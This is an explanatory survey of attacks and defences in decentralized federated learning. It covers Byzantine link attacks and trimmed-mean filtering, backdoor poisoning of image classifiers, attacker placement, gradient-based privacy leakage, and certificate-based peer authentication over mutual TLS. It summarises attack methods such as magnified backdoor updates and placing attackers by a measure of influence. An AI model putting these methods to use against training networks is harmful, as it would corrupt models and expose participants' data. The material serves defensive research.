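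An attacker can also choose a less conspicuous number, such as 1.05 instead of 50. The sorted values are then 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1. The peer drops 0.9 and 1.1, which are both genuine, and keeps the false value. The result is (1.0 + 1.05 + 1.0) / 3 ≈ 1.02.

The false value survived, but it lies between two genuine ones. Any surviving false value must do so if at most $b$ of the values are false. The peer drops the $b$ largest values, and at most $b-1$ of those can be false because the survivor is also false, so at least one genuine value is at least as large as the survivor. The same reasoning applies to the $b$ smallest values. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), which uses the trimmed mean in a form of reinforcement learning, gives a similar explanation. It also points out the drawback that a peer that drops $2b$ values, of which at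 most $b$ are false, discards at least $b$ genuine ones.

Fang and colleagues base their proof on the fact that a number between two others is a weighted average of them. For example, 1.05 = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 1.1. The trimmed mean therefore always equals some weighted average of genuine values, with no separate weight for the false message.

Filtering limits the attacker's influence on the weights but does not remove it. In the example, the trimmed mean would be 1.0 without an attack, and it stays between about 0.97 and 1.03 whatever number the attacker substitutes for the fourth neighbour's 1.0. Without filtering, the attacker could shift this parameter by any amount.

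This range depends on how much the honest peers' parameters differ. If the three unaltered messages had been 0, 1 and 2, the attacker could have produced any result between 0.67 and 1.33. Peers with similar data tend to have similar parameters, so an attacker can shift the result less than when the peers' data are very different.

### How many connections filtering needs

A peer that drops $2b$ of its neighbours' values needs at least $2b+1$ neighbours to learn anything from them. The formula for the trimmed mean works as long as $b$ is less than $(|N_i|+1)/2$. This allows $b = 2$ with four neighbours, but the peer would then drop all four values and keep only its own. In a ring, where each peer has two neighbours, protecting against even one attacked link would mean dropping both neighbours' values.

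Having enough neighbours does not guarantee that information can cross the network. Tseng and Vaidya prove this for a broad class of methods in which machines repeatedly update a number from the latest messages. Each new number must stay within the range of the numbers the machines held before.

Suppose every machine in one group holds 1, every machine in another holds 2, and each machine has only one link from the other group. The machines must allow for one attacked link. A machine in the first group receives a single 2. That 2 might be false and every machine might hold 1, in which case moving above 1 would break the rule, so the machine stays at 1. Likewise, every machine in the second group stays at 2. The groups never agree, even if nobody attacks any link.

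A trimmed mean behaves similarly. In the network from the first section, where only two links join the halves, a peer at the end of one of those links would drop the value from the other half whenever it fell outside the range of values from the peer's other neighbours. The filter would therefore block the most exchange between the halves when they had the most to learn from each other.

For RESIST, Fang and colleagues require that after the removal of any $2b$ incoming links at every peer, the network still contain a group of at least two peers from which information can reach every peer. A large network has too many possible removals to check one by one. If 50 peers have 24 neighbours each and $b = 1$, there are 276 ways to remove two links at each peer, and about $10^{122}$ combinations for the whole network.

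Gaucher and colleagues derive a limit on how many Byzantine neighbours any method can tolerate, which depends on how well the honest peers are connected to each other. In a network where every peer is linked to every other, fewer than a third of the peers can be Byzantine, or at most 16 out of 50. Their best practical method has a proven guarantee for fewer than a fifth, or at most 9 out of 50. Some sparse networks may tolerate more than the general limit, since it applies to the worst network with a given level of connectivity.

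### What RESIST guarantees

The strongest guarantee applies when the same model best fits every peer's data. Each peer has a local objective, a function that measures how badly a model fits its data. If these functions are identical and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere and have a single lowest point, all the peers' models converge to the best model. Their distance from it shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each training step. The proof needs a small enough step size and a large enough $J$, and it assumes that the parameters stay within fixed bounds.

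Peers usually train together because their data differ. In that case, Fang and colleagues prove only that the models come within a certain distance of the best shared model. That distance depends on how far each peer's own best model lies from the shared one, and on the uneven weights that attacks and filtering create, which may make some peers' data count for more than others'.

Their upper bound on this distance is very loose because it multiplies the largest difference between two peers' gradients by a factor that grows with the number of parameters and peers. For 50 peers training a simple classifier with 7,840 weights (784 inputs and ten outputs), the factor is more than 768,000. The bound confirms that peers with nearly identical objectives end up close to the best model, but it is useless for predicting the error in a real network.

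The minimum value of $J$ in the proof is even further from practice. It is larger than the number of possible link removals multiplied by the number of peers, which has more than a hundred digits for the network of 50 peers above. Fang and colleagues used values between 2 and 51 in their experiments. They describe the theoretical minimum as conservative and recommend choosing $J$ by trial. The evidence for the method at practical settings therefore comes from the experiments.

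The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, whose objectives usually have many low points. It ensures that the gradient becomes small, up to an error that depends on the differences between peers. Training then settles near a point where small changes to the model bring little improvement, but the model may still be poor.

Fang and colleagues also examine how much joint training helps when all the data come from the same source. With $N$ examples at each of $M$ peers, the error from having limited data falls at a rate between $1/\sqrt{N}$, the rate for a peer training alone, and $1/\sqrt{MN}$, the rate for training on all the data in one place. With 50 peers, cooperation could thus reduce this error by a factor of about seven at best, but in the worst case it would not reduce it at all.

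Gaucher and colleagues criticise averaging neighbours' parameters directly, even with a filter. They write that this gives a biased estimate of the true average when peers have few connections and different data. In their approach, each peer instead compares its own model with its neighbours' models, and their preferred rule shortens the largest differences without dropping any.

In the example, the neighbours' values differ from the peer's own 1.0 by −0.1, 0.1, 0 and 49. With $b = 1$, the limit is the second-largest size, 0.1, so the rule cuts 49 down to 0.1. If each difference counts for a fifth, as in the plain average, the new value is 1.0 + (−0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.1) / 5 = 1.02, which still takes the honest 0.9 into account. For a whole model, the rule limits the overall size of the difference, so it shrinks every parameter's difference in the same proportion.

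When peers repeat this method, each exchange reduces the disagreement between honest peers, but the attacker's small effects on their average add up. Gaucher and colleagues show that in a poorly connected network, several exchanges can leave the peers further from the true average than when they started. Their calculation is for their own family of methods, but it is a reason for caution about the many exchanges in RESIST, each of which gives an attacker another chance to alter messages.

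### Experiments with attacked links

Fang and colleagues tested RESIST on two standard image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. In the main tests, they divided the images evenly and at random among 50 peers and linked each pair of peers with a probability of 50%, which gives each peer about 24 neighbours and the network about 600 links. The attacker replaced the messages on the attacked links with random numbers between −1 and 0.

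The comparison method was decentralized gradient descent, which also mixes models several times per training step but uses a plain average. Accuracy was measured on 10,000 test images and averaged over all the peers.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Linear classifier | Neural network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers |
| $J$ | 11 | 6 |
| Plain average, no attack | 88.16% | 59.24% |
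| Plain average, one attacked link | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy falls sharply |
| RESIST, accuracy lost to the attack | About 0.7 points with four attacked links | About 0.3 points with one attacked link, 0.6 with four |

The collapse of the plain average confirms that errors spread between peers. If one attacked link had ruined only the receiving peer's model, average accuracy on MNIST would have fallen by less than 2 points. The sharp fall means that many peers whose links were not attacked also ended up with bad models.

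RESIST prevented this collapse, but under a much weaker attack than its theory covers. With $b = 4$, the theory allows four attacked links into each peer, or 200 in a network of 50 peers, but the experiments included only four attacked links in the entire network. Most peers therefore received only genuine messages from their neighbours, while each still dropped eight values for every parameter. These results support filtering against a few attacked links but provide little evidence about performance near the theoretical limit.

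On MNIST, raising $b$ from 2 to 8 lowered RESIST's final accuracy by about 1.1 points. For $b = 8$, Fang and colleagues also raised the chance of a link between two peers to 75% so that each peer would have enough neighbours. A denser network mixes information better, so stronger filtering could reduce accuracy by more if the network were left unchanged.

In tests of network size, the researchers attacked one link for every ten peers. With $J = 11$ on MNIST, training was stable for up to 50 peers, but with 100 peers the accuracy began to oscillate after about 7,000 exchanges. Raising $J$ to 21 restored stability. On CIFAR-10 with 50 peers, $J = 3$ and $J = 6$ both gave higher accuracy than the BRIDGE-like setting $J = 2$. With $J = 9$, learning was slower, but final accuracy was still higher than with $J = 2$.

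The trimmed mean is one of several filters that RESIST can use. The median takes the middle value for each parameter. Krum chooses one complete model that lies close to many of the others, and Bulyan combines this kind of selection with trimming. On MNIST, all four gave similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the median did about as well as the trimmed mean, but Krum did noticeably worse. Fang and colleagues left Bulyan out of the CIFAR-10 tests because of how much computation it requires.

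### Peers with different data

The guarantees are weaker when peers' data differ, so Fang and colleagues also ran experiments on MNIST with the digits split unevenly among peers. In the extreme case, five peers had all the 0s, another five had all the 1s, and so on. RESIST lost about 1% of accuracy with two attacked links and about 3% with four. DRSA, an earlier method designed for Byzantine peers, lost about as much. The losses were smaller when each peer had two kinds of digits.

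Fang and colleagues contrast these results with a gap of about 8% in an earlier test of BRIDGE, which divided the data in the same extreme way but involved Byzantine peers. They attribute the difference to lost data. A Byzantine peer can take its data out of the training altogether, which hurts the model if only five peers have examples of a digit, whereas a link attack leaves every peer's data in place.

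The scale of the attacks may matter just as much. A Byzantine peer with 24 neighbours can send 24 false messages in each round, while the RESIST tests altered messages on at most four links. So the two results do not show that link attacks are inherently milder.

### Attacks that move and attacks that blend in

Fang and colleagues chose the attacked links at random at the start of each run and kept them fixed. Their proof covers attackers who move between links, but they did not test such attackers in their experiments.

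According to *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024), most studies of Byzantine machines assume that the same machines misbehave throughout training, and earlier work by Karimireddy and colleagues showed that training cannot converge if the Byzantine machines change in every round. That result seems to conflict with the guarantee for RESIST.

Random noise probably explains much of the difference. Machines often estimate a gradient from a small random batch of data, and an attacker can hide small changes among the resulting errors. A defence can average out these errors over many rounds, but this helps less if the attacker keeps appearing in different places. The proof for RESIST assumes that each peer computes its gradient from all its local data, which avoids this noise. The proof therefore does not cover peers that train on batches, as is usual for neural networks.

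The content of the false messages also matters. On CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues compared random numbers with three other attacks, which reversed the sign of every parameter, replaced every parameter with zero, or sent an update that looked as if the sender had trained on shuffled labels. Final accuracy differed by up to about 6 points between attack types, but for each type it changed by less than 1 point when the number of attacked links rose from two to four. Reversed signs and zeros tended to do more harm than random numbers.

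The filter's design suggests why, since it drops values that are far from the genuine ones. Neural network parameters are mostly close to zero, so a random number between −1 and 0 is often far enough away to be dropped. Zeros and reversed values are more likely to fall among the genuine values and survive. The small losses in the table above are for random numbers, so they overstate the filter's effectiveness.

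None of these four attacks adapts to the filter, but Gaucher and colleagues tested some that do. In their own attack, Byzantine peers send small changes, scaled to get past the defences, that push the two most weakly connected parts of the network in opposite directions. On MNIST, it disrupted three of the four defences more than two earlier attacks did, while their own method of shortening differences held up well. They assume that attackers know every honest peer's model and can coordinate their messages. Someone who controls a few links would usually know less, but could still learn much from the updates passing along them.

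### Filtering compared with cryptography

Filtering needs no keys, certificates or central authority, so peers can use it even if they cannot securely establish each other's identity. Fang and colleagues consider this situation. Two existing defences rely on secret keys or secret sharing between honest peers, and they regard both as unsuitable for networks without secure links. Filtering also limits extreme updates from dishonest members, whose messages would pass any check of origin, though it may not stop a well-hidden backdoor.

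However, the peers must choose $b$ without knowing how many links an attacker controls. Suppose a peer uses $b = 1$ but two of its four neighbours' values are false, so that it receives 0.9, 1.0, 50 and 50. It drops 0.9 and one 50, then averages 1.0, the other 50 and its own 1.0 to get 17.3. A larger $b$ avoids this error but discards more honest information in every round, even when no one is attacking.

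All of a peer's messages may also arrive over the same Wi-Fi network or through the same router, where one attacker can control every incoming link. In the model, by contrast, an attacker has to capture each link separately. No filter can help a peer whose links are all captured, because it has no genuine messages to compare with the false ones. Filters at its neighbours can still limit how far the damage spreads, provided those neighbours have enough other sources.

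Filters can discard correct values from honest peers whose data is unusual. Suppose one hospital in a network is the only one that treats a rare disease. Training on those patients moves some of its parameters away from everyone else's, and its neighbours' filters drop these values first. The filters cannot distinguish them from false values, since both are extreme.

Filtering doesn't reliably reveal an attack, because a peer drops $2b$ values for every parameter in every round, even when all of them are genuine. The peers may train for thousands of rounds without learning that anyone is on the link. Filtering also leaves the updates readable to anyone who intercepts them.

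A digital signature is computed from the message itself, so checking it exposes a change from 1.0 to 1.05 as reliably as a change to 50. The check needs no estimate of $b$ and works even if the attacker controls all of a peer's links, although the peer then has to do without the updates it rejects. Peers can also combine signatures with filtering. If they reject every update with an invalid signature, $b$ has to cover only the neighbours who might sign a harmful update themselves or lose control of their keys, rather than every link that someone might attack.

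## What can an attacker do once accepted as a trusted peer?

If peer B accepts an impostor as peer A, the impostor receives every update that B sends to A. B also gives the impostor's updates the weight it would have given A's, which is 25% in the ring from the first section. An impostor who convinces all of A's neighbours has the same powers A had.

Researchers have measured what an accepted attacker can do by simulating networks in which some peers are malicious from the start. These simulations do not test impersonation, because the attackers have already been admitted. The results show the harm that could follow if an identity check fails, but not how likely it is to fail. An impostor may also do less harm than a malicious member, for example if it deceives only one neighbour, or if the peer it impersonates keeps sending updates and someone notices the duplicates.

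### Backdoors

Peers can notice a crude attack by testing the model's accuracy. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model handles ordinary inputs correctly and gives the attacker's chosen answer only when an input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. The attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

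In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Yar, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2023) studied such attacks in networks without a server. An expanded version followed in 2024, with Syros as first author. The researchers ran 60 peers as separate programs on one computer. Each peer had 5,200 images from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and averaged its neighbours' updates with its own. Three peers (5%) were attackers that added a trigger to half of their training images and magnified their updates tenfold.

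The first version of the paper reported an attack success rate of 42%, with accuracy on ordinary images falling by at most 2%. The expanded version omits this figure and reports that the backdoor succeeded about 99% of the time once the models were fully trained, while they still classified 97% of ordinary images correctly. The success rate rose during training, so measuring it partway through can make the attack look much weaker than it becomes.

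The attack's final success rate was still 98% when the attackers could see only 20% of the peers and had to choose their positions among those. Uneven data made the attack more effective, because fewer honest peers had enough correctly labelled examples to counteract the false ones.

Yar and colleagues also tested smaller networks of 30 peers on other image collections. On CIFAR-10, three attackers added the trigger to only 0.5% of their images, and the attack's success rate approached 100% after about 100 rounds. The models' accuracy on ordinary images reached about 70% after 200 rounds in all three network shapes tested.

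Attackers can gain more influence if honest updates go missing. In the first version of the paper, crashing four neighbours of every honest peer raised the attack's success rate from 34% to 41%. The expanded version tested random failures of up to six links per peer. The failures generally helped the attackers while the models' accuracy was 80% to 90%, but not at 95% or above, when the backdoor was already working well. Someone on the path between two peers could cause similar losses by dropping messages.

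Results from a simulated vehicle network are less alarming, because joint training diluted the attack. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) simulated 94 vehicles that trained a shared model to recognise malicious messages. An attacker who planted a trigger in the data of ten vehicles made the models accept malicious messages as harmless just over 20% of the time. The attacker needed 70 vehicles to reach 90%. When one vehicle trained alone, altering less than a tenth of its data was enough to reach about 90%.

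The attacker in this study changed only the vehicles' training data, whereas an impostor can send any update. This does not fully explain the difference, because in one of the CIFAR-10 tests by Yar and colleagues, a single attacker among 30 peers succeeded with 0.5% altered data and no magnified updates. The learning task and the vehicles' changing connections may also matter. Neither study therefore establishes how many attackers other networks can safely tolerate.

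### Where attackers do the most harm

The two versions of the backdoor paper differ on which networks are most vulnerable. The first version found simple random graphs less resilient than two more complex kinds of network. The expanded version found scale-free networks the most vulnerable. In these networks, a few peers, called hubs, have many more links than the rest, so an attacker who takes over a hub can reach many peers directly.

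The number of direct neighbours is only part of an attacker's reach, since honest peers pass on what they have learned from a bad update. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, therefore add up the influence that spreads through the network over $T$ rounds:

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{k \in M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(W^t)_{ik}$$

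Here $H$ is the set of honest peers, $|H|$ is their number, and $M$ is the set of malicious peers. $W$ is the mixing matrix from the first section. The entry $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the weight of peer $k$'s model in peer $i$'s model after $t$ rounds of mixing.

Suppose three peers form a line and give each neighbour's model a weight of 1/3. An attacker in the middle reaches each end with a weight of 1/3 per round, for a total of 2/3 over two rounds. An attacker at one end also reaches its neighbour with a total weight of 2/3, but it reaches the far peer with only 1/9 because its influence must first pass through the middle. The score after two rounds is the average of these totals over the two honest peers, which is 0.67 for the middle position and 0.39 for the end.

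The measure leaves out local training, which may weaken or preserve the attack. To test it, Gabrielli and Tolomei trained models on handwritten digits in networks of 50 peers for 30 rounds. Five peers were attackers and added a trigger to 20% of their training images. The table shows the average success rate over five runs:

| Network | Attackers placed at random | Attackers placed using the measure |
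|---|---|---|
| Scale-free, with a few hubs | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Dense core with a sparse periphery | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| Five loosely connected communities | 27.2% | 64.7% |
| Links between peers that are close together | 32.3% | 48.9% |
| Ring of ten tightly connected groups | 38.6% | 44.0% |

An attacker's position mattered most in networks where peers had very unequal roles. In the ring of groups, randomly placed attackers did nearly as well as carefully placed ones.

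Attackers in the most central positions can do less harm than attackers placed elsewhere. In *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025) used attacks that aimed to ruin the models' accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. They trained models to recognise items of clothing in networks of 25 peers, five of them malicious. Where links joined peers that were close together, attackers in the most central positions reduced accuracy to 34.3%, attackers placed at random to 21.4%, and attackers spread across the network to 20.6%. Central peers may all sit in the same part of a network, where they influence the same neighbours.

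In a network with hubs, centrally placed attackers did slightly more damage than randomly placed ones, leaving accuracy at 19.3% rather than 21.1%. Placement made little difference in random graphs where all peers had similar numbers of links. When a fifth of the peers were malicious, even random placement ruined the models. Spreading the attackers out had a clearer advantage in one network of 50 peers with five attackers, where it increased the accuracy lost over all of training by about 45% compared with random placement.

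An impostor may have little choice of position in the network, because it can only take the place of a peer whose identity it can steal. In that case, the results for random positions are the better guide. The higher figures apply to an attacker who can choose a target, and Gabrielli and Tolomei assume that this attacker knows the whole network and that the network's links stay fixed.

An attacker's position can also make a defence look better than it is. Gabrielli and Tolomei retested BALANCE, a defence in which peers ignore models that are too far from their own, in networks of 20 peers with four attackers. With the attackers in the positions used in BALANCE's original evaluation, the backdoor success rate was 39.2% in a random graph and 16.0% in a ring. Moving the same four attackers raised the rates to 99.8% and 82.4%.

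### What a neighbour can learn and control

An impostor can try to learn about other peers' training data from the updates it receives, because each update contains traces of its sender's data. In a membership inference attack, the impostor uses a model to work out whether a particular example was in its training data. A more serious attack reconstructs the examples themselves from a gradient.

*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* compares such attacks with and without a server. Without a server, a peer sees each neighbour's model separately instead of only a combined one. Until the models converge, each reflects its owner's data more strongly than other peers' data.

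Suppose five peers form a chain and each averages its own model with those of its neighbours. The fifth peer's update reaches the first with a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/54, while the second peer's update reaches it with a weight of 1/2. The first peer's model therefore depends mainly on its own data and its neighbour's. In experiments with networks of 32 and 36 peers, a curious neighbour could infer whether a record was in the training data more accurately than an ordinary participant in federated learning could, until the peers' models became nearly identical.

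More links between peers reduce this leak by mixing the models faster, but they also let each peer see more of its neighbours' models. An attacker that receives updates from a victim and all of its neighbours can separate the victim's latest gradient from the rest of the victim's update. The study used such gradients to reconstruct images from batches of 16 CIFAR-10 photographs, with results equivalent to those a malicious server could have obtained.

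An attacker with the same connections can also take complete control of the victim's model in one round if the victim uses a plain average. It could then plant a backdoor or make the model useless. In experiments, the attacker used this control to make the victim's next update reveal more of its data, and reconstructed images from batches of 64. In a different attack, a malicious neighbour pushed the victim's model to memorise its training data. This roughly quadrupled the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data, which made membership inference easier.

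Secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates, offers little protection if an attacker can compare two sums that differ only by one peer's update. For example, if one malicious peer receives a sum of 16 and another receives the sum of the same updates without peer A's, which is 12, then A's update must be 4. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* points out that an attacker needs to impersonate or compromise only one additional peer to do this. The attack works with any secure aggregation method because it uses only the correct sums.

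*When Topology Betrays Privacy* extends this to groups of colluding peers that follow the training protocol and pool the sums they receive. With enough sufficiently different sums, they can separate the honest peers' updates even if they do not know the weights in those sums. In a fully connected network with equal weights, every colluding peer learns the same thing, so adding colluders does not help. In sparse networks, peers have different neighbours, so they receive different sums. If all peers start from the same known model, colluders can recover individual updates exactly in the first round. In later rounds, they can recover a peer's model after local training, but not how that round's training changed it.

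### Whether removing the server protects privacy

*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* concludes that decentralized learning is no more secure than federated learning. It argues that a malicious peer learns more than a participant in federated learning, who sees only the server's combined model, and that a peer with enough connections becomes as powerful as a malicious server. Any well-connected peer could therefore have the power that only the server has in federated learning.

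Other researchers disagree. According to *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, some studies find that decentralization has a privacy advantage on information-theoretic grounds. Such an analysis looks for a limit on how much an observer can learn about the data from the messages they see, whatever method they use. The limit holds only for the messages and observers it covers, so it could hold for one way of exchanging updates while attacks still succeed against peers that send complete models to a neighbour with many connections.

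The disagreement depends partly on what an attacker can see. The argument against decentralization is based on the assumption that anyone can connect to any peer and that peers have no reason to trust their neighbours. If the network limits each peer to a few fixed neighbours, an attacker may see only a small part of the training, while a server without secure aggregation receives every update. Enforcing such limits usually requires someone who can see the whole network, and they could abuse that position just as a server could.

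The effect of decentralization also depends on whom participants trust. Removing the server can help if they distrust it and know their neighbours well, but it exposes their updates to more people they distrust if the server was the only party they trusted. According to the paper, peers who connect only to trustworthy neighbours can be secure, but this is a strong assumption about people's behaviour and the software they use. Impersonation undermines this assumption, since B may have good reasons to trust A and still be sending its updates to someone else.

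### Limiting a neighbour's influence

Peers can try to limit the effect of an accepted attacker's updates. Yar and colleagues tested the trimmed mean against backdoors, using a version that dropped the highest and lowest values, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Six of the 60 peers in this test were malicious, so some honest peers may have had more than the one malicious neighbour this setting is designed to handle.

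They also tested clipping, which shrinks an update if its overall size, or norm, exceeds a limit:

$$U_C = \frac{U}{\max(1,\ \lVert U \rVert / C)}$$

Here $U$ is the update, $\lVert U \rVert$ is its norm, and $C$ is the limit. With a limit of 0.1, an update with a norm of 5 shrinks to a fiftieth of its size, while one with a norm of 0.05 stays the same. A single limit of 0.25 for all updates, including the peer's own, reduced the success rate to 40% but also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

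Yar and colleagues therefore used a clipping limit of 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1 for the peer's own. After 200 rounds, the attack's success rate was zero and the model's accuracy was 96%. They did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. On CIFAR-10, they had to leave clipping off in the early rounds, because strict limits could prevent the peers' models from reaching a common starting point.

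Clipping also weakens privacy, because a peer's model depends more on its own data when the peer takes less from its neighbours. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* found that a similar method made general attacks on the model less effective but tended to make it easier for a malicious neighbour to extract private information.

### Detection by neighbours

A malicious peer usually sends updates to several neighbours, who can compare what they find in them. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence based on this, called ARGUS. A peer that receives an update searches for a small pattern that makes the updated model choose the same class for different images. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours for the patterns they found, and rejects the update if enough of them look similar.

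The comparison is necessary because honest updates can also look suspicious. A peer with mostly cat pictures will send an update that makes its neighbours' models more likely to answer "cat", and a neighbour may mistake this for a backdoor. But neighbours tend to find different, random-looking patterns in an honest update, whereas the patterns they find in a real backdoor resemble the same trigger. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, peers that relied only on their own search rejected 82% of all updates. Comparing patterns reduced this to 14%, about the share they would have rejected if they had rejected only the attackers' updates.

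Biswas and colleagues tested networks of 16 peers, each with three neighbours. Two of the peers were attackers. The results for CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data were:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 43.2% |
| Clipping with two limits | 24.9% | 38.4% |
| Multi-Krum, which keeps models close to each other | 15.1% | 47.4% |
| ARGUS | 1.7% | 53.3% |
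| Rejecting exactly the attackers' updates | 0.1% | 54.7% |

Clipping did much worse in this retest than in its designers' experiments. On another handwriting dataset, it left an attack success rate of 57.7%, while ARGUS and Multi-Krum both reduced it to zero. Biswas and colleagues criticise clipping because it depends on well-chosen limits and its designers don't explain how to set them, so the result may be partly due to the limits used in the retest.

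ARGUS still accepted 20.0% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and rejected 1.1% of honest ones. To compensate for these errors, each peer keeps a record of its neighbours and permanently excludes any whose updates it repeatedly rejects. If errors in different rounds are independent, then after 50 rounds a peer has a less than 0.01% chance of having failed to exclude a given malicious neighbour, and at most a 0.02% chance of having wrongly excluded a given honest one. Both chances remain below 1% after allowing for the correlation between rounds seen in the experiments.

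These results apply to small visual triggers that all the attackers share. ARGUS does not cover backdoors that respond to an ordinary feature of an image, such as the colour of a car. It also requires every peer to have more honest neighbours than the number of confirmations needed to reject an update. The number of confirmations needed should exceed the expected number of attackers, who could otherwise confirm false accusations against honest peers.

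The method also depends on reliable identities. A peer counts confirmations from different neighbours, and the count means little if one attacker can impersonate several of them. If an impostor sends malicious updates as A, the neighbours will exclude A, even though A did nothing wrong.

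## How can a peer prove its identity when no server vouches for it?

Any machine can create a key pair, so holding a private key does not show that its owner is a particular hospital or phone. Other peers need some evidence that the key belongs to that owner. They also need a way to stop accepting the key if someone steals it.

A network could avoid managing many keys by giving all its members the same secret, but this only distinguishes members from outsiders. A compromised member could then impersonate any other, as Rescorla (2026) warns in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard for encrypted internet connections. Even an outsider may be able to redirect connections between honest members so that a peer reaches the wrong one. Each peer therefore needs its own key.

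### Enrolment with a certificate authority

Organisations that train a model together can run their own certificate authority. To enrol, a peer creates a key pair and sends the authority a signing request containing its public key and name. The authority checks the request and returns a signed certificate. The private key never has to leave the peer's machine.

An attacker could replace a peer's certificate request in transit, and the certificate authority would then certify the attacker's key under the peer's name. OpenFL's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)*, part of the manual for a federated learning framework, describes a phone check that prevents this. The peer's software displays a hash of the request, and the person who runs the authority phones the peer's operator, who reads the hash aloud. The person who runs the authority signs the request only if that hash matches the hash of the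 request received. This works if the caller has the right number and would notice if someone else answered.

An attacker could also replace the authority's reply with one containing a false authority certificate. The peer would then trust anyone whose certificate the attacker had signed. NVFlare's *Distributed Provisioning*, from the manual for a similar framework, describes a check against this. The administrator sends the peer a hash of the authority's certificate by a separate, trusted route, and the peer's software compares it with the certificate in the reply. If users skip this optional comparison, the software still checks that the files in the reply are consistent with each other, but an attacker can produce consistent files too.

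OpenFL also offers a faster method. The authority creates a token valid for 24 hours, and the applicant's machine exchanges it for a certificate valid for a year. The token must be sent over a secure channel, since anyone who copies it and uses it first could get a certificate in the applicant's name.

Both frameworks use a server for training, but peers can enrol in the same way. P2PFL's *Communication Encryption with Mutual TLS* describes how this decentralized federated learning library uses certificates. Each peer has two, one for opening connections and one for answering them. The library does not distribute certificates, so operators have to distribute, renew and revoke them themselves.

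The authority does not have to be online during training, because a peer only needs the authority's public key to check another peer's certificate. But the authority still decides who may take part. It could admit an attacker or issue someone else a certificate in peer A's name. An intruder who took over the authority could do the same, as happened at DigiNotar.

### The mutual TLS handshake

On most websites, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, both ends do. Suppose peer A opens a connection to peer B. In TLS 1.3, the handshake works as follows:

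1. A sends a random value, its public number for key agreement and a list of the encryption methods it supports.
2. B replies with its own random value and public number. Both peers can now compute the shared keys, and they encrypt everything that follows.
3. B asks for A's certificate and sends its own.
4. B signs a hash of the whole conversation so far, including both public numbers.
5. B sends an authentication code for the conversation, computed with a key that comes from the shared secret.
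6. A checks B's certificate, signature and code. If they are valid, A sends its own certificate, signature and code for B to check.
7. The peers exchange updates over the encrypted connection.

The signature in step 4 exposes the key substitution described earlier, as the signature in the Station-to-Station protocol does. If an interceptor replaces the public numbers, A's record of the conversation differs from the one B signed, so A ends the connection before sending an update.

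The interceptor could try other replies, but A can detect each of them:

| What the interceptor sends to A | What A finds |
|---|---|
| B's certificate and B's signature | The signature covers different public numbers from the ones A saw |
| B's certificate and the interceptor's signature | The signature does not match the public key in the certificate |
| A homemade certificate in B's name | The authority did not sign the certificate |
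| The interceptor's own valid certificate | The certificate names someone other than B |

If the interceptor passes on both public numbers unchanged, B's signature is valid, but the interceptor cannot compute the shared key and so cannot read or alter the updates.

If an interceptor presents its own valid certificate, A can detect this only by comparing the name in the certificate with the name A expected. The TLS standard leaves this comparison to the designers of each application. A peer that checks only whether the authority signed the certificate would accept any member in place of any other.

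NVFlare compares the name in a certificate with the expected name when the connection software provides the certificate's name. Some connections made with gRPC, a widely used communication library, do not provide that name to the side that opened them. NVFlare accepts these connections and relies on a check by the answering side and further checks within the application.

B, the answering peer, also needs strict settings. If A sends no certificate, or one from an unknown authority, the standard allows B to continue without knowing who A is. It also allows B to send data before A has proved its identity, and a model sent this early would go to whoever had connected. B should therefore refuse connections without a valid certificate and wait for the handshake to finish before sending its model.

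TLS 1.3 also prevents an attacker from simply reflecting signatures. The signed data contain a different phrase for each side of the connection, so a signature that B made when answering a connection is not valid for opening one. Rescorla notes that many applications use the same certificate for both roles, a practice researchers have not analysed extensively.

### When someone steals a key

A thief who copies A's private key can connect to other peers as A, but TLS limits what else the thief can do. The thief cannot decrypt traffic recorded before the theft, provided the peers used fresh key agreement and erased their temporary keys. To read A's new connections, the thief must actively intercept them rather than just listen. The thief also cannot use A's key to impersonate B to A.

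Someone who steals the temporary keys of an open connection can keep reading its traffic until it closes, because TLS derives later keys from earlier ones. Peers can stop this by opening a new connection with fresh key agreement, so reconnecting from time to time is safer than keeping one connection open throughout training.

The authority can withdraw A's certificate by adding its serial number to a signed revocation list. According to a University of Tartu lecture, such a list gives its issue date and may give the date of the next list. A peer that has been offline may have an old list, and an attacker on the path can block a newer one. The peer must then either risk accepting a revoked certificate or reject certificates that may be valid. Encryption Consulting, a company that sells certificate management, warns that outdated lists can lead to both errors.

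If peers refuse to use revocation lists more than three days old, a thief can use a revoked certificate for at most about three days after the revocation, even with peers that an attacker has cut off from new lists. But if the authority fails to publish a list for more than three days, the peers will reject each other and training will stop.

A peer can also ask the authority whether a certificate has been revoked each time it connects, as browsers did in the DigiNotar case. This gives a more recent answer, but the authority must always be reachable and learns which peers are in contact. Let's Encrypt, a public certificate authority, ended this service in August 2025 and now publishes only revocation lists, according to Encryption Consulting.

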